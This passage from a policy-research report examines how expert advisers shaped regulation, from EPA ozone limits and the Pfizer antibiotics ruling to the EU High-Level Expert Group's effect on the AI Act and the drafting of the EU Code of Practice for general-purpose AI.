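In 2015 the EPA lowered the health limit for ozone to 0.070 ppm, the top of the range that the committee had recommended nine years earlier. New research had appeared by then, so the 2006 advice doesn't deserve all the credit for the change. Still, a study would have counted the advice as rejected if it ended in 2008, but as at least a partial success if it ended in 2015.

### Pfizer and the European duty

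European courts developed a similar duty in a dispute about antibiotics in animal feed. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, decided in September 2002, the authorities wanted a stricter rule than their scientists had recommended, the reverse of the ozone case. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes the judgment and a companion case.

Farmers used virginiamycin, an antibiotic that only Pfizer produced, to make animals grow faster. Denmark banned this use in 1998 because it feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. The European Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for an opinion. The committee found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and said that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats, which the committee said added nothing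 new. In December 1998 the Council nevertheless banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from animal feed as a precaution.

Pfizer challenged the ban, partly because it contradicted the committee's conclusion. The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. It held that the Council could disregard the committee's opinion because the committee's role was only to advise, but that the Council had to give specific reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion".

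The Council met this standard partly by using the committee's own analysis. According to the court, the Council relied mainly on matters the committee had examined in its opinion, but reached a different conclusion about whether to act. A record of the committee's verdict alone would show a complete rejection of its advice, even though the Council used its analysis to help justify the ban.

The court was also flexible about when the authorities had to consult. It held that they normally needed a proper opinion from the EU's scientific committee and could act without one only in exceptional circumstances. The committee's short reply about the rat study did not count as a proper opinion. But the court found the circumstances exceptional, because the authorities had learned enough from the committee's earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments to take the study into account.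 In the companion case, the authorities had banned another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, without asking the committee about it. The court accepted that they could rely on the committee's opinions about similar drugs and on reports by other official bodies.

Segnana approves of this balance because scientists have no democratic mandate to decide how much risk a society should accept. The court said much the same about the committee's members. The ozone ruling drew a similar line, but on the ground that Congress had left the final judgement to the EPA. In both places, a panel has more influence when it makes a clear factual claim that its government would have to rebut than when it recommends a level of caution.

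### What American committees have to publish

Much of this evidence exists because the United States has required its advisory committees to work in public since the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The Act applies to most groups that federal agencies set up or use to get advice from people outside the government. An agency must file a charter stating the committee's purpose, announce meetings in advance, normally hold them in public, and keep minutes. It must also let the public inspect the committee's reports and working papers, except for material protected by freedom-of-information law. The committee's members must represent a fair balance of viewpoints.

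These rules made the FDA studies possible. Daval and colleagues took the votes from the agency's published minutes. Only two of the 409 meetings had a topic they could not classify because the meeting had been closed.

The Act is much less help with decisions that agencies make outside committee meetings. It does not require an agency to explain why it didn't call a committee, and it imposes no general duty to give reasons for rejecting advice, which is why the Clean Air Act's provision matters. Subcommittees that report to a full committee rather than directly to the agency can usually meet in private, so the public may see members approve a recommendation without seeing how they reached it. The Act also doesn't cover the agency's own discussions about what to do with the advice, so a researcher can know how a panel voted without knowing whether officials had already made up their minds.

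### What the experts themselves report

Another way to learn about influence is to ask the advisers. The European Commission has more than a thousand expert groups that help it prepare new laws. *How does the European Commission use scientific expertise* (Rimkutė and Haverland, 2014) reports a 2011 survey of 423 academic scientists who had served on these groups, of whom 120 replied. The questions followed Boswell's distinction between instrumental, substantiating and legitimising use.

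About 82% of the scientists agreed that scientific knowledge had gone into the legislative proposal, and 90% agreed that this knowledge had been relevant to drafting it. Only 18% thought that the Commission department in charge had used science for its reputation rather than to write the proposal.

Of the same people, 70% also agreed that the department had used science to justify choices it had already made. 44% had noticed it looking for scientific arguments to support its own position, and 42% thought it had used scientists to gain influence over other departments, the Council or the European Parliament. More people disagreed (54%) than agreed (35%) with the statement most relevant here, that the Commission had a clear vision of the new law and the presence of scientists did not change it.

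Rimkutė and Haverland conclude that instrumental use dominates. The survey supports this as a description of what scientists believe, but advisers have reasons to see themselves as influential. They may also not know what officials had planned before the first meeting or what happened to the text after the last one. In a statistical check of which answers went together, agreement with the statement behind the 70% figure grouped with the statements about instrumental use, and Rimkutė and Haverland decided that its wording was too general.

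The survey also covers only the period before the Commission publishes a proposal, when the Parliament and national governments may not yet be paying much attention. Rimkutė and Haverland suspect that the Commission may use science more strategically once it has to defend the proposal. The survey barely covers digital policy, since only one of the scientists who responded (under 1%) had advised the department for the information society.

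### Comparing the advice with the law

Researchers have started to look for evidence that does not depend on memory. Christensen, in *Studying expert influence*, argues that there is surprisingly little systematic evidence of how much experts affect policy, partly because research methods have changed so little. He proposes supplementing interviews, surveys and detailed case histories by measuring how closely a policy matches what the experts wanted, searching laws for passages that reuse their wording, and tracing who cites their reports.

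Scandinavia is a good place to study how often governments follow their expert panels. Swedish ministers often begin work on a law by appointing a commission of inquiry to review the evidence, weigh the options and propose legislation. Researchers can therefore compare the commission's text with the government's bill. Holmgren and Dahlström (2024) have collected data on how the Swedish government prepared its bills between 1975 and 2022. In Norway, a University of Oslo project plans to apply text-reuse and citation analysis to the reports of expert commissions.

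Shared wording is better evidence than a citation, but it does not solve the problem of who chose the experts. Ministers decide what a Swedish commission will investigate, and if they also tell it roughly what to propose, its draft may pass into law almost word for word without changing the government's mind. Forum and Hesstvedt (2026) are studying the related question of when Norwegian governments appoint members of their own parties to advisory commissions.

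Citations can also reveal a slower kind of influence. *Unpacking the influence of policy advice using citation network analysis* treats reports by officials, scientists and consultants as a network and traces how one piece of advice affects later ones. A report that ministers ignored may still be the starting point for the next commission, much as Weiss expected.

### How far the lessons apply to AI

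An FDA committee usually considers one product and votes on a question with two possible answers, but Daval and colleagues found that the wording of the questions varied a great deal and may have affected the votes. A panel on AI may have to advise all at once on how developers should test models, what they should document and when they should report an accident. A regulator can adopt half of one recommendation and postpone another, so there may be no single vote or number to compare with the result. An 88% agreement rate for such a panel would mean little unless someone had also decided how much weight to give each recommendation.

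Drug and air-quality regulators also have more settled methods than AI regulators do. The EPA and its committee disagreed about how much an experiment on 30 people could prove, but they agreed on how to measure ozone and lung function. A panel on AI may first have to persuade officials that a test for a dangerous ability actually measures that ability. The lack of settled methods could increase the panel's influence, because officials without a method of their own may adopt the panel's. It could also give a reluctant regulator an easy excuse for rejecting the panel's advice, since the science is in fact uncertain.

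The third difference is access to data. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until it has satisfied the FDA, so the agency can insist on another trial. Providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU need no such approval before release. The AI Office can demand information and evaluate a model, but it must choose to use those powers, and the company will often know much more about the model than the Office or its advisers. In the *Pfizer* case, both sides could argue over published studies of resistant bacteria. If the only detailed test results for an AI model are in the developer's files, a panel will struggle to write an opinion strong enough to require a serious scientific response.

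## Did the EU's High-Level Expert Group shape the AI Act?

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The group published its main advice in 2019 and closed in July 2020, nine months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Its advice probably determined several of the subjects covered by the binding duties on makers of high-risk AI systems. It had much less influence on what those duties require, and almost none on the rules for general-purpose models.

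### Who sat on the group

The Commission chose the group's members through an open call in spring 2018. According to the register entry in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the Commission wanted the group to write ethics guidelines, recommend future policy and help prepare legislative proposals. The last task formally linked the group's work to lawmaking.

Half the group's members came from industry. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* counted 23 from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and 26 including lobbying associations. It counted only four experts in ethics, alongside ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. The software company SAP had three links to the group: an employee, its lobbying association Digitaleurope, and the chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Ursula Pachl of the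 European consumer organisation BEUC, a member of the group, thought that industry dominated it and found it remarkable that it included no academic expert on data protection.

The group was therefore partly an expert panel and partly a stakeholder forum. Even its best-known critic, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz, represented the European University Association. The group's industry ties complicate any claim about its influence, because when the Commission followed its text, people from the regulated companies had already accepted that text. These ties do not prove that anyone gave biased advice, and engineers at AI companies knew things that few outsiders knew in 2018.

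The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in December 2018, with ten requirements, and the final version in April 2019, with seven. After more than 500 public comments on the draft, the group merged eight of the requirements in pairs, kept the other two and added one on societal and environmental well-being. In June 2019 it issued 33 recommendations on policy and investment. Neither the guidelines nor the recommendations were binding, and the group wrote in the draft that the guidelines were not a substitute for regulation.

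### From seven requirements to Articles 9 to 15

Articles 9 to 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contain the main technical duties for high-risk systems. The table compares them with the seven requirements, as summarised in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

| Requirement in the guidelines | Closest duty in Articles 9 to 15 | How the wording changed |
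|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 | The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. The aim of empowering people dropped out. |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15 | Providers must manage risks and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A fallback plan became optional. |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 | Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. Privacy stayed mostly in data protection law. |
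| Transparency | Articles 12 and 13 | Systems must keep logs and come with instructions for the organisations that use them. Explanations for the people affected went into a separate article. |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10 | Providers must look for harmful biases in their data and reduce them. There is no general duty of fairness. |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | It survives in recital 27 and as a possible subject for voluntary codes of conduct. |
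| Accountability | Articles 11 and 12 | Providers must keep technical documentation and logs that an authority can check. Redress for people harmed is not part of these articles. |

Six of the seven requirements have at least a partial counterpart in binding law. In most cases, legislators kept the part that an engineer can document and an inspector can check. For example, the guidelines called for a fallback plan, but Article 15 mentions backup plans only as one way to make a system robust.

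The institute ALLAI, whose founders included members of the group, noticed many of these gaps in the Commission's original proposal. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #3b* found that the proposal had fully incorporated many of the requirements but not human autonomy, privacy, explainability, non-discrimination, or societal and environmental well-being. ALLAI asked that people affected by an AI system's decisions have a right to an explanation. The 2019 guidelines had already called for one wherever a system has a decisive impact on someone's life.

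Article 86 of the final 2024 Act gives people a right to an explanation, but only for certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The idea was in the group's guidelines but missing from the Commission's 2021 proposal. By the time the Act was adopted, the group no longer existed, and its former members were lobbying in the same way as other interested parties.

None of the duties in the table is enforceable yet, because the 2026 amendments postponed them.

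### Would the Act have contained these duties anyway?

The dates are consistent with influence. The group published its guidelines before the incoming Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised a law on AI, and two years before officials produced the legal text.

The European Commission also gave the group unusually specific credit. In the explanatory memorandum to its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, published in April 2021, the Commission described the requirements for high-risk systems as "derived from the Ethics Guidelines of the HLEG". This links the group's advice to one chapter of the law, but the Commission did not explain how the group's reasoning had led to any particular duty.

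The Act that the Parliament and the Council adopted is vaguer. *Recital 7*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says the high-risk rules should "take into account" the guidelines and a European declaration on digital rights. Recital 27 lists all seven requirements but describes them as non-binding principles to inform voluntary codes and standards.

Other parts of the memorandum weaken the case that the group shaped the Act. The Commission wrote that many careful companies already met the proposed requirements, and that a "plethora" of ethical codes contained similar principles. That made the law easier to defend, but it also suggests that officials could have chosen the same subjects without the group. Another source was the Parliament's own draft regulation on AI ethics, adopted in October 2020, which the Commission took into account. The Commission also designed its proposal to fit existing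 product safety law, which already relied on technical documentation and on checks before sale.

The wording of Article 14 is weak evidence that the group influenced the Act. In the checklist in its 2019 guidelines, the group asked developers whether they had provided a "stop button" or another way to end an operation safely. Article 14 calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Emergency stops are common on machinery, so the Commission's lawyers could have thought of one without the group, but both documents place the button under human oversight.

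The Act's rules on who checks compliance are closer to what business wanted. The Commission's 2020 public consultation received 1,215 responses. More than half of the respondents who gave a view on enforcement, especially business associations, wanted companies to assess their own high-risk systems and authorities to step in afterwards. ALLAI wanted outside assessors for every high-risk system. Under the Act, most providers of systems on its list of sensitive uses can assess themselves.

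Members and officials also disagree about how closely the group worked with the people preparing the law. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper setting out its plans for regulation. Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had written it without direct input from the group and without waiting for its final results. Members learned its contents from the press. The two concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

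The European Commission, by contrast, lists the White Paper among the initiatives for which the group's recommendations served as a resource. Both accounts could be true, because officials could use the published guidelines without talking to the group's members. In that case, the group would look more decorative than the memorandum suggests on Boswell's test of how closely experts' work is tied to decisions. Its influence would also be closer to the slow "enlightenment" that Weiss described than to that of a panel settling the terms of a rule.

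The evidence supports only a limited claim that the group shaped the Act. The Act would probably have regulated data, documentation and robustness without the group, because product law and many other sources pointed that way. The group more plausibly influenced how the Commission selected and labelled the requirements, and how prominent human oversight became. It is hard to trace any test, number or deadline in Articles 9 to 15 to the group, because its guidelines contained very few.

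### The dispute over red lines

The group argued most bitterly about what to forbid. Klöver and Fanta report that Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, they proposed red lines that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as in China, automated facial recognition of individuals, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

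Metzinger says industry representatives then pushed to remove the term from the whole document. Pachl made the same complaint and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, as a leading opponent. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Both accounts come from people who lost the argument, and outsiders have little to check them against. *The role of experts in the decision-making process of the European Union* (Zara, 2024) notes that such groups are difficult to study because their meetings are secret.

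The December 2018 draft supports part of the story. Its section on these uses already had the milder heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", and a note explained that members had not agreed how serious the concerns were. The draft warned that large-scale scoring of citizens by public authorities endangered freedom and autonomy, especially if disproportionate. For scoring within a limited area of life, it asked for transparency and ideally a way to opt out. An opt-out is a safeguard for a practice that remains legal, so the group had moved some way from a ban before the public saw any text.

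In March 2019, Metzinger (2019) told an audience at the European Parliament that no non-negotiable red lines remained in the guidelines. A month later he published an article calling them a case of "ethics washing", meaning that companies promote a debate about ethics to delay or prevent laws. In extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he described the guidelines as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also as the best in the world on the subject. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) was also disappointed. He had helped Metzinger write passages that were left out of the final version.

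Industry was not responsible for every deletion. The draft had a section on long-term risks, such as AI that becomes conscious or improves itself without supervision. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. The final guidelines reduced it to a footnote saying that members disagreed.

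### What became of the red lines

The group returned to red lines within three months. DataEthics' *A human centric approach to AI*, written from inside the group, had said that the group would keep working on them after the guidelines. In June 2019 the group recommended a ban on the mass-scale scoring of individuals. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* lists this ban first in its selection of the recommendations. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had been on opposite sides over the guidelines, shared responsibility for drafting the proposals. The digital rights organisation Access Now disliked the recommendations' emphasis on getting more people to use AI, but in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* it applauded the proposed ban.

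Three of the four red lines that Klöver and Fanta mention later reached the AI Act in some form.

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | The Act bans scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. |
| Identifying people by facial recognition | The Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people. |
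| AI that conceals what it is | Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. |
| Research on autonomous weapons | None. The Act does not cover military systems. |

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. So companies and governments have had to respect a version of two red lines for almost two years, while the duties derived from the guidelines have not yet taken effect.

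This does not show that the group caused the bans. Genicot finds in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* that legislators explicitly took China's Social Credit System as their inspiration for the ban on social scoring. That project dates from 2014, and legislators could have read about it without the group's help. The wording of the ban does not suggest the group's influence either, because the group had asked for a ban on scoring at "mass scale", whereas the Act's ban depends on how the score affects the person, regardless of how many people are scored.

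Others also pressed for a stronger ban on social scoring after the group closed. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf. Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the group for the Commission, and several colleagues called for more protection in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (2021). Legislators eventually extended the ban to private companies. Human Rights Watch called for a still broader ban in *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Ban Social Scoring* (2023), to cover systems such as an Austrian algorithm that affects which jobseekers get help from the state. The group may have helped to get a ban onto the Commission's agenda, but others decided its scope.

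Metzinger's criticism of the guidelines holds up better than his broader charge of ethics washing. The red lines did disappear from the guidelines. The ethics debate may have delayed a law, but it did not prevent one. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late, and the suspension suited companies that wanted no new rules.

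Metzinger also wrote in 2019 that, realistically, only the next Commission could draw convincing red lines. That Commission proposed some red lines in 2021. In July of that year, he told Forschung & Lehre (2021) that the basic European idea was exactly right. He explained that ethically trustworthy technology was meant to give Europe an advantage over American and Chinese competitors.

### Why the group had little influence on general-purpose models

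The group wrote for AI systems that each did one type of task. Its 2018 draft stated that "all current AI is still domain-specific". The Commission built its proposal on the same assumption, classifying a system as high-risk according to its intended purpose, such as sorting job applications. A duty to use representative data makes sense for that system, because a provider can ask whether the data represent the likely applicants. The duty is much harder to apply to a language model that might be used both to sort applications and to write software.

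Legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models while negotiating the bill, after the group had closed. The group had therefore given no advice on which models should carry extra duties, how much computation should trigger those duties or how developers should test for dangerous abilities. In recital 27, which creates no legal duty, the legislators asked developers to apply the group's seven principles to AI models "when possible".

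The group's work came closest to the AI Act in a section on long-term risks that it later cut. In a footnote to the 2018 draft, the group warned that a self-improving AI might stop sharing human values even if its designers had carefully built them in. Six years later, legislators included models that escape human control or train other models in recital 110's explanation of systemic risk. They credited "international approaches" with identifying such risks and did not mention the group.

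## How far did independent experts decide the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI?

Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, so they had far more direct control over the Code than the High-Level Expert Group had over the AI Act. They set the Code's structure and much of the method developers use to assess the most capable models. They had less freedom over the parts that large companies opposed most. Of four requirements that can be traced from the first draft to the final text, two became much weaker after companies objected, and a third remained despite their objections, but with exemptions. The fourth became stricter, but the experts seem to have taken most of its numbers from the Act itself.

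### The Code's legal effect

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Legislators did not specify which evaluations to run or how many days count as undue delay. As the European Commission (2024) explained in its call for participation, Article 56 instead requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" a code of practice that fills in such details. Providers can rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard replaces it.

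The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, describes itself as guidance on existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. The Commission and the AI Board, on which national governments sit, then confirmed that the Code adequately covers the Act's duties for general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

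Those duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaching them until August 2026. A fine can now reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal commentary, notes that the Commission must consider a provider's commitments under a code when it sets the amount. Following the Code therefore gives a company some protection if it loses a dispute, although the commentary warns that signatories could also face penalties for breaking their commitments.

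The Commission could have given the Code "general validity" through an implementing act. It had not done so by February 2026, when the European Ombudswoman, who investigates poor administration in EU bodies, asked how it would decide. The 2026 amendments have since removed that power.

The Ombudswoman's inquiry also raised the question of who could correct the experts. A Member of the European Parliament had complained that the Code seems to excuse providers, in some circumstances, from the Act's requirement to keep up-to-date information about their models' energy use. The Commission answered that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* dates the start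 of the inquiry to 19 February 2026.

If the Commission is right about its role, officials who dislike one measure in a finished code must either accept it or reject the whole code. This strengthens the experts' position on small points. It also gives officials a reason to settle disagreements with the experts before the final text appears, when outsiders cannot see what changed.

### Thirteen authors and a thousand participants

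The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and for gender and geographic balance. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former Member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and the law professor Alexander Peukert. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* that three European lawmakers had questioned how the Commission was making the appointments.

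The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three covered only models with systemic risk: one dealt with assessing risks, one with reducing them by technical means, and one with governing them inside the company. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission. They could comment on drafts and attend meetings, but the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text.

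The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025, and gave participants between two and four weeks to comment on each. After comments on the first draft closed, they had three weeks to deal with 354 submissions and publish the second draft. They missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 for the final version by ten weeks.

In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs warned that suggestions they had accepted might later be removed, and that unchanged passages might be ones they had not yet reached. Unchanged wording in the early drafts therefore does not necessarily mean that the chairs had rejected a request. The second draft also has boxes in which the chairs explain what they changed and sometimes which groups had asked for it, a direct record of reasons that few expert panels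 leave.

The experts built on earlier work. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* ends with a list of their sources, which included the AI Act, existing best practice, a G7 code of conduct and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies had made in 2024. Some of the Code's measures may therefore have come from the companies that would have to follow them.

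Officials also contributed to the text. The AI Office gave the chairs legal advice and added a note to the second draft's chapter on types of systemic risk. The note suggested that some of the chapter might belong in the Office's own guidelines instead, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for companies that refuse to sign the code.

The second draft also contained sample performance indicators, some with numbers an inspector could check. For example, a company would give independent assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs dropped all the indicators, told participants not to expect them back, and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

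### Illegal discrimination

In the first draft, "large-scale illegal discrimination" was one of six risks that signatories would have to treat as systemic. This could occur, for example, if many employers sorted job applications with a model that illegally disadvantages older applicants. The chairs kept this risk on the mandatory list in the second draft but narrowed it, excluding deliberate misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression. They also added a separate list of "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to privacy and other fundamental rights.

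Google and Microsoft then asked for discrimination to move to the optional list. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained confidential papers that the two companies had sent to national governments, and found that both used identical wording for this request. The third draft moved discrimination to "other types of risk for potential consideration", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. A provider would have to examine it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

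The final Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of them, but signatories must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks.

The identical wording shows that Google and Microsoft coordinated or drew on the same source, but not that they persuaded the chairs. The order of events and the direction of the change are consistent with persuasion, but the Act could also explain the change. It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and even a fairly weak model can reject job applicants illegally. The chairs had already put this criterion first among their considerations in December 2024, while keeping discrimination on the mandatory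 list. The companies therefore had a respectable legal argument, which the chairs may have accepted on its merits, under pressure, or both.

### External evaluation

The chairs' first draft gave signatories a broad duty to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or a suitable outside company. The chairs left open who would qualify as a tester and when testing would be unnecessary, and asked participants for answers.

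They received conflicting ones. According to the chairs' note in the second draft, providers thought that there were too few competent testers and feared a "de facto pre-approval regime", in which nobody could release a model without an outsider's permission. Other participants wanted compulsory testing before release. The chairs responded by requiring "qualified external assessors" in only two situations:

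- The provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market.
- The provider lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for example because the assessment needed secret national security information.

A provider that searched in good faith and found no assessor could rely on its own staff and explain why. A provider could also reject an assessor's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office.

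The third draft again required external risk assessments, including model evaluations, before release. The legal scholar Martin Ebers objected in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the Act contains no such requirement. Article 55 calls for model evaluation and adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave, but does not require outsiders to do it. Recital 114 mentions independent external testing only as an alternative to internal testing.

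The final Code still requires signatories to use independent external evaluators unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, or they cannot find a qualified evaluator despite looking early. Both exceptions resemble the December 2024 compromise.

Of the four, this is the best evidence that the experts influenced the Code. Legislators had left external testing optional, and the companies that would have to sign the Code had resisted a strict mandate. The chairs had some support from civil society groups, which had asked for compulsory testing. But neither side got what it wanted, and the conditions under which a company needs an outside evaluator came largely from the chairs' attempt at a compromise.

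### Copyright checks on other people's datasets

AI developers train models partly on datasets that other organisations have collected. If the collector copied books from a pirate site, a developer that buys the dataset may not know. In the first draft, the chairs asked signatories to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract for such data.

The experts made the duty to check datasets more demanding in the second draft. For a private dataset, the developer would have to make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to get assurances from the supplier and check whether they were plausible. If it had no adequate assurances, as would be likely for a dataset that anyone can download, it would have to read the dataset's description and examine random samples, but not check every work.

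Google and Microsoft argued that the copyright measures would make them "demonstrate proof of compliance" and would "reverse the burden of proof". The third draft reduced the check to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". According to Ebers, this meant information about whether the web crawler that collected the data had obeyed robots.txt, a file website owners can use to tell crawlers to stay away. A developer could therefore satisfy the measure without examining any of the data.

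The final Code has no separate measure for third-party datasets, and the duty to check them was dropped rather than merged into another measure. The copyright chapter had twelve sub-measures in the first draft, eleven measures in the second and six in the third. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counts five in the final version. Merging measures can reduce the count without weakening the duties, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes that draft's copyright section as simpler and clearer.

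Companies fought hardest on the copyright chapter. The lobby group BusinessEurope called it "make or break" for the Code. A non-profit representative who followed the drafting told Corporate Europe Observatory that the resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The outcome is consistent with that account, since the Code kept external evaluation but dropped the dataset check. Companies were not the only critics. Ebers did not object to the dataset check as policy but argued that a code meant to clarify the Act could not add to it. Commission lawyers could have reached the same view.

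### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The first two drafts repeated the Act's phrase "without undue delay" for reporting serious incidents and set no deadline in days. Participants liked the measure but wanted to know what counted as a serious incident and how to find and report one. In the second draft, the chairs therefore listed what a report should contain and asked companies to concentrate on incidents that are easier to detect, such as deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. They left violations of fundamental rights off that priority list, although the Act's definition of a serious incident includes them. Reporting near misses had been a commitment, but the chairs now only encouraged it.

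The final Code sets deadlines for a first report:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents are among its clearest technical requirements. But Article 73 of the AI Act had already set deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for much the same types of incident involving high-risk systems, and the experts probably extended these to general-purpose models. The Code's 5-day deadline has no counterpart in Article 73, so it is more likely that the experts chose it themselves.

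### Which way the requirements moved

The table compares the first draft with the final Code.

| Requirement | How it moved | Who had asked for less | Who had asked for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal discrimination | Weaker: from a risk that every signatory must assess to one that it may have to consider | Google and Microsoft | Civil society groups |
| External evaluation | Narrower but more precise: still required, with two exceptions | Model providers | Civil society groups |
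| Checks on third-party datasets | Stronger in the second draft, weaker in the third, then gone | Google and Microsoft | Writers and other rightsholders, who wanted more disclosure of training data |
| Incident deadlines | Stricter: from "without undue delay" to between 2 and 15 days | No known request | Participants asked for clarity, but not specifically for these limits |

Four requirements are not a fair sample of the whole Code. Critics drew attention to discrimination and copyright because those parts had become weaker, while uncontested measures received much less publicity. The experts may have had the most influence on these uncontested measures, such as how a company should set levels of risk or document its evaluations.

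### Access for model providers

Providers met the chairs in workshops closed to other participants. The first took place before any draft existed, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). At that stage, a participant can influence the draft without having to argue against text that others have already seen.

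According to Corporate Europe Observatory, fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations had to use the working groups and large online sessions. They submitted questions through an app and voted for their favourites, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Van der Geest said organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

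The Commission denied that technology companies had enjoyed more access than others. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google made the opposite complaint, that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, similarly describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society".

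Google was right that providers were a small minority, with only a few dozen among roughly 1,000 participants. But being outnumbered matters little when a small group of experts writes the text and nobody votes on it. A company that can explain its objection to a chair in a small meeting has an advantage over a charity that must win an online poll to ask a question.

Talking to providers separately also made sense, because they knew how their models worked and would have to carry out the measures. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could count as a compromise. He noted that the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society, but the office had done so while giving providers direct access.

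The providers' greatest advantage was that they could refuse to sign. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign, and Google cast doubt on its participation. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, promised that the Code would create no "extra burden". Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US Mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, and that the drafters would therefore give the companies enough to make them sign.

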